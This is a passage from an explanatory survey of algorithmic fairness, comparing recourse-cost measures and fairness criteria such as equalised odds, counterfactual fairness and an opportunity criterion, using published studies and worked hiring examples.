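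In their study of credit and income data, Cavus and Yardimci also applied three methods for making predictions fairer and measured how much further disadvantaged applicants had to move than privileged ones to reach a better outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reweighting the training records often made predictions fairer. On the Taiwan credit data, it raised the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates in a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.91. But across the datasets, it also raised the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121, and resampling the records to balance the groups raised it to 0.0125. The differences between methods were statistically significant (p = 0.0016), but the gaps are only about 1% of the scale. Two other measures, the number of features to change and the margin by which the new record passes, did not differ significantly.

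A third method, which resamples records near the decision boundary, lowered the average gaps on both of those measures. Cavus and Yardimci recommend it as good for both predictions and recourse. On the income data, it brought women's acceptance rate close to men's but made the model accept qualified women 61% to 77% more often than qualified men, so whether it made predictions fairer depends on the criterion.

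Barrainkua and colleagues found larger effects with a different measure. Social burden counts only qualified people whom the model wrongly rejects, and multiplies their average cost of recourse by the share of qualified people it rejects. Using the UCI Adult income data and a neural network, they compared an ordinary model with one adjusted to equalise true positive rates, and with their own method, which gives extra weight in training to qualified people who face high costs. They generated recommendations in three ways. The burden on the worst-off racial group was:

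| Method of generating recourse | Ordinary model | Equal true positive rates | Training weighted by burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 1.28 | 1.55 | 0.79 |
| CCHVAE | 6.25 | 11.20 | 4.03 |

Equalising true positive rates increased the burden in every row, although the Growing Spheres results varied a lot between runs. The evidence on the effort required of all rejected people is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because the adjustment lowered that effort with Growing Spheres but hardly changed it with the other two methods.

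Weighting by burden reduced the worst-off group's burden without reducing accuracy, which stayed between 81% and 82%. But the gap between racial groups widened in all three rows, for example from 0.01 to 0.16 with Wachter and colleagues' method. Barrainkua and colleagues accept this because a lower burden for everyone seems better than an equal but higher one, although a strict equality-of-effort criterion would rule out the change.

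*Fair Recourse for All* starts with models that have already been made fairer and tests whether recourse can be equalised as well. Its system produces up to five recommendations that should work for similar proportions of each group. On the Adult data, at least one recommendation worked for 99% of one racial group and 100% of the other. On the Alzheimer's data, at least one worked for 85% of one sex and 86% of the other. When the system instead had to give the groups an equal number of widely effective recommendations, success on the Alzheimer's data fell to about 61% for both sexes. Equalising recourse is therefore possible in these datasets, but it can leave more people in both groups without an effective recommendation.

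Some of the recommended changes are also hard to regard as actions. In the Alzheimer's data, the features treated as changeable include the score on a cognitive test, which a patient cannot decide to raise. In a criminal justice dataset, they include the person's age at their latest arrest. Realistic constraints would exclude many such changes from the reachable set, so the high success rates may reflect generous assumptions about what people can do.

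### A statistical distance is not a human cost

The same recommendation can require very different amounts of effort from different people. Barrainkua and colleagues describe an algorithm that advises every rejected student to retake a standardised test. This advice is easy to follow for students who can afford tutoring and several attempts, but hard for those with little money or free time. If both kinds of student need 20 more points, their efforts will count as equal under any measure based only on scores.

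The energy distance has further weaknesses as a measure of effort. It treats a gain and a loss of the same size alike, though gaining a qualification takes work and losing one may take none. It also depends on units, so an analyst's choice of scale can decide whether a year of education counts for more than ten extra working hours a week. Bynum and colleagues allow for better measures, since L can represent "whatever problem-specific choices we make to account for effort". But the definition gives no guidance on those choices, and they can determine which group appears to bear the greater burden.

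*An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* reports that nobody had seriously tested the commonly used cost functions, either for their mathematical behaviour or against human judgement. In its experiments, a model that infers costs from pairwise comparisons of which change is harder performed best, but only with the help of large language models standing in for human judges. The result therefore still needs checking with people who would have to make the changes.

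Real cases of recourse are also hard to find. Bell and colleagues knew of no public dataset that records people acting on algorithmic recommendations. The nearest equivalent they found was the reason codes that US lenders give to refused applicants. One code is for having too many bank cards with high balances, but it does not specify how many are too many or how far the balances must fall. One of Boxer and Neill's requirements in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles* is that people who follow a recommendation should reliably get the better outcome. Someone who pays off two cards may be refused again despite the effort, and a distance calculated in advance would not show this.

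A lender could collect better evidence by recording how many months refused applicants take to qualify and how much money they spend to do it. Both measures use the same units for every group, although a month's delay or a hundred dollars is harder for some people to bear. The records would also have to include applicants who gave up, because an average over only those who succeeded would leave out many people for whom the effort was too great.

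## How the criteria differ from earlier equal-opportunity tests

In algorithmic fairness, "equal opportunity" usually means a test that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed. An analyst takes the people who are truly qualified and checks whether the algorithm accepts the same proportion of them in every group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

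Each side of the equation is a group's true positive rate. A bank that meets this criterion gives customers who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one, whatever their group, but the criterion places no limit on how the bank treats customers who would default. Equalised odds, a stronger criterion from the same paper, adds the same equation for Y = 0, so unqualified people must also have the same chance of acceptance in every group, which means equal false positive rates.

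Hardt and colleagues offer both criteria as improvements on demographic parity, which requires the same overall acceptance rate in every group. They object that an employer could meet it by hiring qualified people from one group and unqualified people from another. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* adds that a university could meet it by admitting only the women who had faced the fewest barriers. Demographic parity also rules out a perfectly accurate predictor when groups are qualified at different rates. The two 2016 criteria always allow such a predictor. They also give a decision maker whose predictions are poor for one group a reason to collect better information about that group.

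### Fixing the qualification or fixing the decision

The 2016 criteria start with people who have the same true label and compare the decisions they receive. The group criterion of Bynum and colleagues starts with people who receive the same decision and compares their features. When records of actual decisions are enough to check it, the difference is one of order:

Equalised odds: Ŷ is independent of A, given Y

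Group opportunity criterion: S is independent of A, given Ŷ

The second line has the form of predictive parity, but with the opportunity set S in place of the label Y. Predictive parity requires that people who receive the same decision are equally likely to be qualified in every group. The two criteria are the same if S and Y both indicate only whether someone is qualified.

*Counterfactual Fairness* describes a known conflict between predictive parity and equal true positive rates, and concludes that no rule can satisfy both if one group is qualified more often than the other and the decision does not reveal exactly who is qualified. This is correct for equalised odds, but there is an exception for equal true positive rates. Suppose 60% of majority applicants and 40% of minority applicants are qualified. An employer hires every qualified applicant, along with 37.5% of the unqualified majority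 applicants and 16.7% of the unqualified minority applicants. In both groups, the true positive rate is 100%, 80% of those hired are qualified, and no rejected applicant is qualified. The rule therefore passes the 2016 criterion, predictive parity and the group opportunity criterion for S = {Q}, although an unqualified majority applicant is more than twice as likely to be hired as an unqualified minority applicant.

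Using the true label also creates a problem when decisions affect it. Blandin and Kash (2021), in *Fairness Through Counterfactual Utilities*, consider defendants who will reoffend only if they go to prison. If an algorithm predicts that they will reoffend and a judge jails them, they do reoffend, and the records class them as people who did not deserve release. An algorithm can satisfy equal true positive rates through such self-fulfilling predictions. Blandin and Kash instead count a person as qualified if some available algorithm would have produced a good outcome for both the person and the decision maker. The opportunity criteria avoid this problem because they do not use Y, but earlier decisions can also shape S, for example when someone gains less experience because employers keep rejecting them.

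### Five tests applied to four hiring rules

The following table applies the tests to four rules from earlier sections. An applicant is truly qualified if their score X is above 0, and S = {X}. Scores have the same distribution in both groups under the first three rules. Under the fourth, majority applicants have a one-point head start that nobody can change. Percentages are listed for the majority first, then the minority. The test results and this section's other calculations on hiring rules follow from the definitions and are not in the papers.

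| Rule | Demographic parity | Equal true positive rates | Equalised odds | Counterfactual fairness | Group opportunity criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire all majority applicants, and minority applicants who are qualified | Fails (100% / 50%) | Holds (100% / 100%) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Hire by lottery, at a different rate in each group | Fails (90% / 10%) | Fails (90% / 10%) | Fails | Fails | Holds |
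| Hire from the majority by lottery and nobody from the minority | Fails (90% / 0%) | Fails (90% / 0%) | Fails | Fails | Undefined for offers |
| Hire everyone above 0, where the majority has a head start | Fails (84% / 50%) | Holds (100% / 100%) | Holds | Fails | Fails |

The original hiring rule passes the 2016 criterion because it discriminates only among unqualified applicants, whom that criterion does not cover. Kaul (2018), in *Margins and opportunity*, raises the same objection about university admissions. A university could equalise true positive rates and still admit weak students through wealth or influence while scrutinising weak students from a protected group more closely. The hiring rule fails both equalised odds and the opportunity criterion.

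The lottery, by contrast, fails equal true positive rates but passes the opportunity criterion, so neither criterion implies the other. An auditor who used both would flag all four rules but miss the employer in the previous example, who hires every qualified applicant and favours the majority among unqualified applicants.

The last row reflects a disagreement about what is unfair. An employer who hires exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors, so the hiring satisfies the 2016 criteria. A single lottery for all applicants passes the four older tests because everyone has the same chance of a job, but it still fails the opportunity criterion for S = {X} as long as the majority keeps its head start.

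### Changing a person's group

Counterfactual fairness keeps a person's background variables and changes the group. A predictor satisfies it if, for every possible record (x, a), every decision y and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The arrow means that an intervention sets A to the value shown. This also changes the features that the group affects, but not U.

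*Counterfactual Fairness* illustrates the criterion with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone will overcharge them, even though it never uses race. If the relationships are linear, the insurer can fix this by using both colour and race, which lets it correct for the group's preference for red cars and in effect set prices by aggressiveness.

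Under the common hiring threshold, a minority applicant with a score of −0.5 would have scored 0.5 with the head start and got the job, so the rule is counterfactually unfair. Even a perfectly accurate predictor can be unfair in this sense, which *Counterfactual Fairness* accepts. If belonging to a group makes people more likely to default on loans because of circumstances they did not choose, the paper opposes basing lending decisions on default itself.

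The thresholds that offset the head start, 0 for the minority and 1 for the majority, satisfy both counterfactual fairness and the group opportunity criterion for S = {U_X}, where U_X is the part of the score that excludes the head start. More generally, a predictor that depends only on chance and on background variables unrelated to group is counterfactually fair, and it passes the group criterion if S contains only such variables. The lottery shows that the converse is false. Counterfactual fairness also no longer guarantees the group criterion once S includes a feature that group affects, such as the LSAT score that Bynum and colleagues added in the law school study. The two thresholds fail the 2016 criterion because the employer hires every qualified minority applicant but only 59% of qualified majority applicants.

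### Is counterfactual fairness just demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that this causal reasoning adds little. They show that a counterfactually fair algorithm has equal acceptance rates, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with equal acceptance rates counterfactually fair. They also compare three published counterfactual fairness methods with three simple benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks did better on fairness, accuracy and speed across several datasets. Those two preserve the order of people within each group, much as Roemer compares people by rank.

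Silva replies that equal rates are not enough, because for any predictor with equal rates, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and makes the predictor counterfactually unfair. In an extreme case, scores have the same distribution in both groups, and an employer hires minority applicants with scores above 0 and majority applicants with scores below 0. The employer hires half of each group, yet every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group. This rule also fails the opportunity criterion, since the average score of those hired is 0.80 in the minority group and −0.80 in the majority group.

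Whether counterfactual fairness brings equal rates across groups depends on the causal model. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that it does in the Berkeley case, assuming that no hidden factor influences both an applicant's sex and the other variables. Counterfactual fairness then has the same weakness there as demographic parity, because it counts the difference in overall admission rates as a violation even though the difference disappears within departments.

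When hidden common causes link a protected attribute to a decision, the decision can satisfy counterfactual fairness despite a large disparity between groups. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) analysed risk scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The causal graph they inferred from the data and some background knowledge contains no path by which race affects the score, so COMPAS automatically satisfies counterfactual fairness for race. But Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to receive a high score, and the estimated effect of causes associated with both race and the score was 23 to 28 points.

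This conclusion depends on the graph, which assumes that race has no effect on a person's criminal record. That assumption is hard to believe, and Rho and colleagues describe how a biased judge could create such an effect. But their analysis does show that a large racial gap can pass the test if an analyst classes it as an association instead of an effect. The opportunity criteria do not depend on that classification, because they hold race fixed and compare features regardless of how the association arose.

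Even a correct graph may not determine whether an algorithm is counterfactually fair. Rho and colleagues therefore sample many models that fit both the graph and the data, and report the range that contains 95% of the results. For defendants under 30 who faced a felony charge and had more than two prior offences, being over 30 would have raised the chance of a high score by between 1 and 25 percentage points. A range this wide is of little use in an audit that must measure the size of the effect. The group opportunity criterion can give a single answer from the same kind of records, but only if the analyst assumes which features are mutable and that they are independent of the immutable ones.

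### Holding the label or the record fixed

*Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, a 2018 conference paper by Zhang and Bareinboim, keeps the true label from equalised odds and adds a causal model. It starts from the fact that very different rules can have the same error rates. If race, prior convictions and a demographic feature always take the same value as each other, three classifiers that each use only one of them have the same gap in false positive rates. Yet the classifier that uses race discriminates directly, the one that uses convictions works through a consequence of race, and the one that uses the demographic feature relies on something race does not cause. The difference matters in US law because a plaintiff must show a causal connection between a practice and a statistical disparity.

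They divide the gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. For the direct part, they imagine changing a person's race only where the classifier uses it, and keep everything else, including convictions, the same. For the indirect part, they change only the convictions, to what they would have been for someone of the other race. The spurious part is whatever remains. They prove that the three parts, with suitable signs, add up to the whole gap.

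The method can detect a disadvantage even when the groups' false positive rates are equal. Under the common hiring threshold, for example, both rates are 0%. The direct part is zero, since the employer ignores group. But 68% of unqualified minority applicants would have scored above 0 with the majority's head start, so the indirect part is 68 percentage points. The spurious part cancels it exactly, because majority applicants who are unqualified despite their head start have lower values of U_X than unqualified minority applicants do. People with the same label therefore have different backgrounds in the two groups. Equalised odds misses this disadvantage, which can be found with the opportunity criterion for S = {U_X}.

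Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*, use "equal opportunity" to mean that an applicant's chance of admission stays the same when their sex is changed and their test score is not. In their simulated example, a model trained on a biased committee's past decisions gives a woman with a score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. Their correction averages the model's predictions over the two sexes, which gives both applicants 77%. The condition is a formal standard, and the common hiring threshold meets it. The threshold also meets the opportunity criterion if an analyst uses the person-centred conditional and compares only people with the same covariates. The two criteria still differ on the lottery, which fails the condition of Wang and colleagues because changing an applicant's group changes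 their chance of a job.

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues call counterfactual fairness "affirmative action" because the test score changes along with the applicant's sex. The woman's chance of admission then rises to 78% and the man's falls to 76%. They say a decision cannot satisfy both this condition and equal opportunity, but a decision that ignores the score can. On the Adult income data, accuracy was 78.6 for their original model, 77.4 for the equal-opportunity version and 77.1 for the affirmative-action version.

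The different uses of the name are easy to confuse. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute to Hardt and colleagues' 2016 paper the requirement that people with the same recorded features receive the same treatment, but that is Wang and colleagues' condition. Their own contribution is to apply such conditions to what happens after the decision. In data from a government training programme, they found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to obtain an internship. A programme can admit people on equal terms and still produce a result like this if some of them lack transport or have children to look after. None of the criteria in the table, including the opportunity criterion, would detect this disparity, because they assess only the decision.

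### Earlier definitions based on changing the outcome

The criteria described so far change a person's group or compare people who share a label. A few earlier proposals are closer to the criteria of Bynum and colleagues because they concern what would turn a rejection into an acceptance. Kaul calls a change that does this an opportunity, and measures effort by the size of the change. He considers only changes in one direction, from the average unqualified member of a person's own group towards the average qualified member. Otherwise, if a classifier favours men, a woman could formally get accepted by becoming a man, an opportunity he calls hollow.

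His first criterion, mobility, takes the average distance of qualified members from the decision boundary and subtracts the average distance of unqualified members. The difference must be the same for the protected group and everyone else. Under the common hiring threshold, qualified and unqualified minority applicants are both 0.80 from the boundary on average, so the difference is 0. For the majority, the distances are 1.29 and 0.53, so the difference is 0.76. The rule fails because majority applicants have a larger margin against rejection and, if rejected, are closer to the threshold.

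The opportunity criterion gives the same result here but uses different information. Mobility uses true labels to find the direction of change and reduces each person's position to one distance. The opportunity criterion compares whole distributions without labels, though it requires someone to choose S.

His second criterion, contrast, requires the average gap in scores between qualified and unqualified people to be the same in each group. This is meant to prevent a college from choosing carefully among most applicants while guessing among those from a protected group. When the score is used as the probability of acceptance, the gap equals the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Contrast therefore has the same weakness as the opportunity criterion. The 90% and 10% lottery passes because the two rates are equal within each group. Kaul tested a simple classifier, built from averages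 of the data, on income records. It gave ten groups roughly equal mobility and contrast, but often made substantially more mistakes than standard methods.

*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for lenders who may not use sex or race in their decisions. A program alters a rejected applicant's record until the lender's model accepts it. A second model then predicts the applicant's sex from the altered record. If women's records often have to look like men's before the lender's model accepts them, that model may be biased. The criterion requires these changes in predicted sex to be equally common for rejected women and rejected men.

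Like the opportunity criteria, this test fixes the new decision and examines the features that go with it. But it uses no causal model, so an altered record may contain combinations of features that no real change would produce. It also leaves out everyone whose sex the second model predicts wrongly from their original record. In the hiring example with the head start and equally large groups, the best prediction from the score alone is "majority" for anyone above 0.5. Every rejected majority applicant is below 0, so the model classifies all of them as minority applicants and the test drops them, leaving nobody to compare with the rejected minority applicants.

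### Would everyone prefer a different rule?

Satisfying a fairness criterion can make a decision worse for the people it is meant to help. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that many causal criteria have this effect in almost every population. Their main example is a college with limited places. Everyone with a stake in its admissions wants more students to graduate, and they differ only in how much weight, if any, they give to admitting more students from a disadvantaged racial group. For counterfactual fairness and several related criteria, any admissions policy that satisfies the criterion has an alternative that all of these people prefer. In a simulation of 100,000 applicants, the alternatives led to more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

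If the college knows only race and test scores, and applicants could have had any score in the other group, counterfactual fairness requires the college to admit by lottery. Under this criterion, each applicant's chance of admission must equal the average chance over all the scores they might have had in the other group. For the applicant with the best chance, the average can equal that maximum only if every score in it has the maximum chance. Everyone in the other group must therefore have the same chance, and applying the criterion again extends this to all applicants.

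For criteria based on error rates, the proof first shows that any policy without a cut-off within each group can be improved. If a college admits some applicants from a group while rejecting others from the same group who are more likely to graduate, it can swap them. More students then graduate and the number from each group stays the same, so everyone prefers the new policy. But once the college has chosen cut-offs that fill its places and satisfy one part of the criterion, almost any small change in the population will cause them to violate another part. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that the argument does not depend on the criterion being causal, and they prove a similar result for ordinary equalised odds.

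It also applies to the group opportunity criterion when S is the score itself and its distribution differs between groups. If an employer uses cut-offs, the scores of those hired can match across groups only if both groups have the same cut-off. The two groups' score distributions must then have the same shape above the cut-off and the same shape below it, which is very unlikely. Any other rule that satisfies the criterion must hire some people ahead of better-qualified members of their own group, and everyone would prefer to swap them.

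The argument fails if the distribution of S is the same in every group, because a common cut-off then satisfies the criterion and swapping cannot improve anything. The thresholds of 0 and 1 are an example for S = {U_X}, provided the majority's head start is exactly one point. Nilforoshan and colleagues recognise a similar exception for counterfactual fairness when race shifts every test score by the same amount, but they think it would be rare.

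Suppose instead that half of majority applicants have a head start of two points and half have none, and that the employer sees only scores and groups. With a majority threshold of 1, a majority applicant with U_X between −1 and 1 gets a job only with the head start, and so has a 50% chance. To satisfy the group criterion, the employer has to toss a coin for every minority applicant whose score is between −1 and 1. With a cut-off of 0 instead of the coin, the employer would hire just as many minority applicants, and the average score of those hired would rise from 0.48 to 0.80. The individual criterion is even more restrictive, because it requires equal chances for majority applicants with the same U_X, whose scores can be two points apart. If a higher score never reduces anyone's chances, only lotteries can satisfy it.

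A less detailed opportunity set gives a mixed result. With S = {Q} and enough jobs for all qualified applicants, hiring exactly those applicants satisfies the criterion, and nobody who values high scores has reason to object. But suppose there are jobs for only half of all applicants and majority applicants again have a one-point head start. The table compares a common cut-off with the only pair of cut-offs that satisfies the criterion:

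| Majority / minority | Common cut-off | Cut-offs that satisfy the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.30 / 0.70 |
| Share hired | 69% / 31% | 76% / 24% |
| Share of those rejected who are qualified | 49% / 28% | 34% / 34% |
| Average score of everyone hired | 1.40 | 1.38 |

The criterion leads the employer to hire fewer minority applicants and accept lower scores overall. It resembles counterfactual predictive parity, which requires that rejected applicants from each group be equally likely to have graduated had the college admitted them. This is the one criterion for which Nilforoshan and colleagues could not prove a general result, but they show that when the disadvantaged group has a lower average chance of graduating, which is common, it too leads to policies everyone would reject.

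These results count against requiring employers to satisfy the opportunity criteria, which is different from using the criteria to measure whether opportunities are equal. Nilforoshan and colleagues argue against criteria used as rules for designing decisions. A regulator who agrees with Bynum and colleagues that the remedy is to change the process that produces unequal qualifications would try to reduce the head start, for example through better schools or training. If a regulator instead ordered the employer in the last table to adjust its cut-offs until the criterion held, minority applicants would get almost a quarter fewer jobs.
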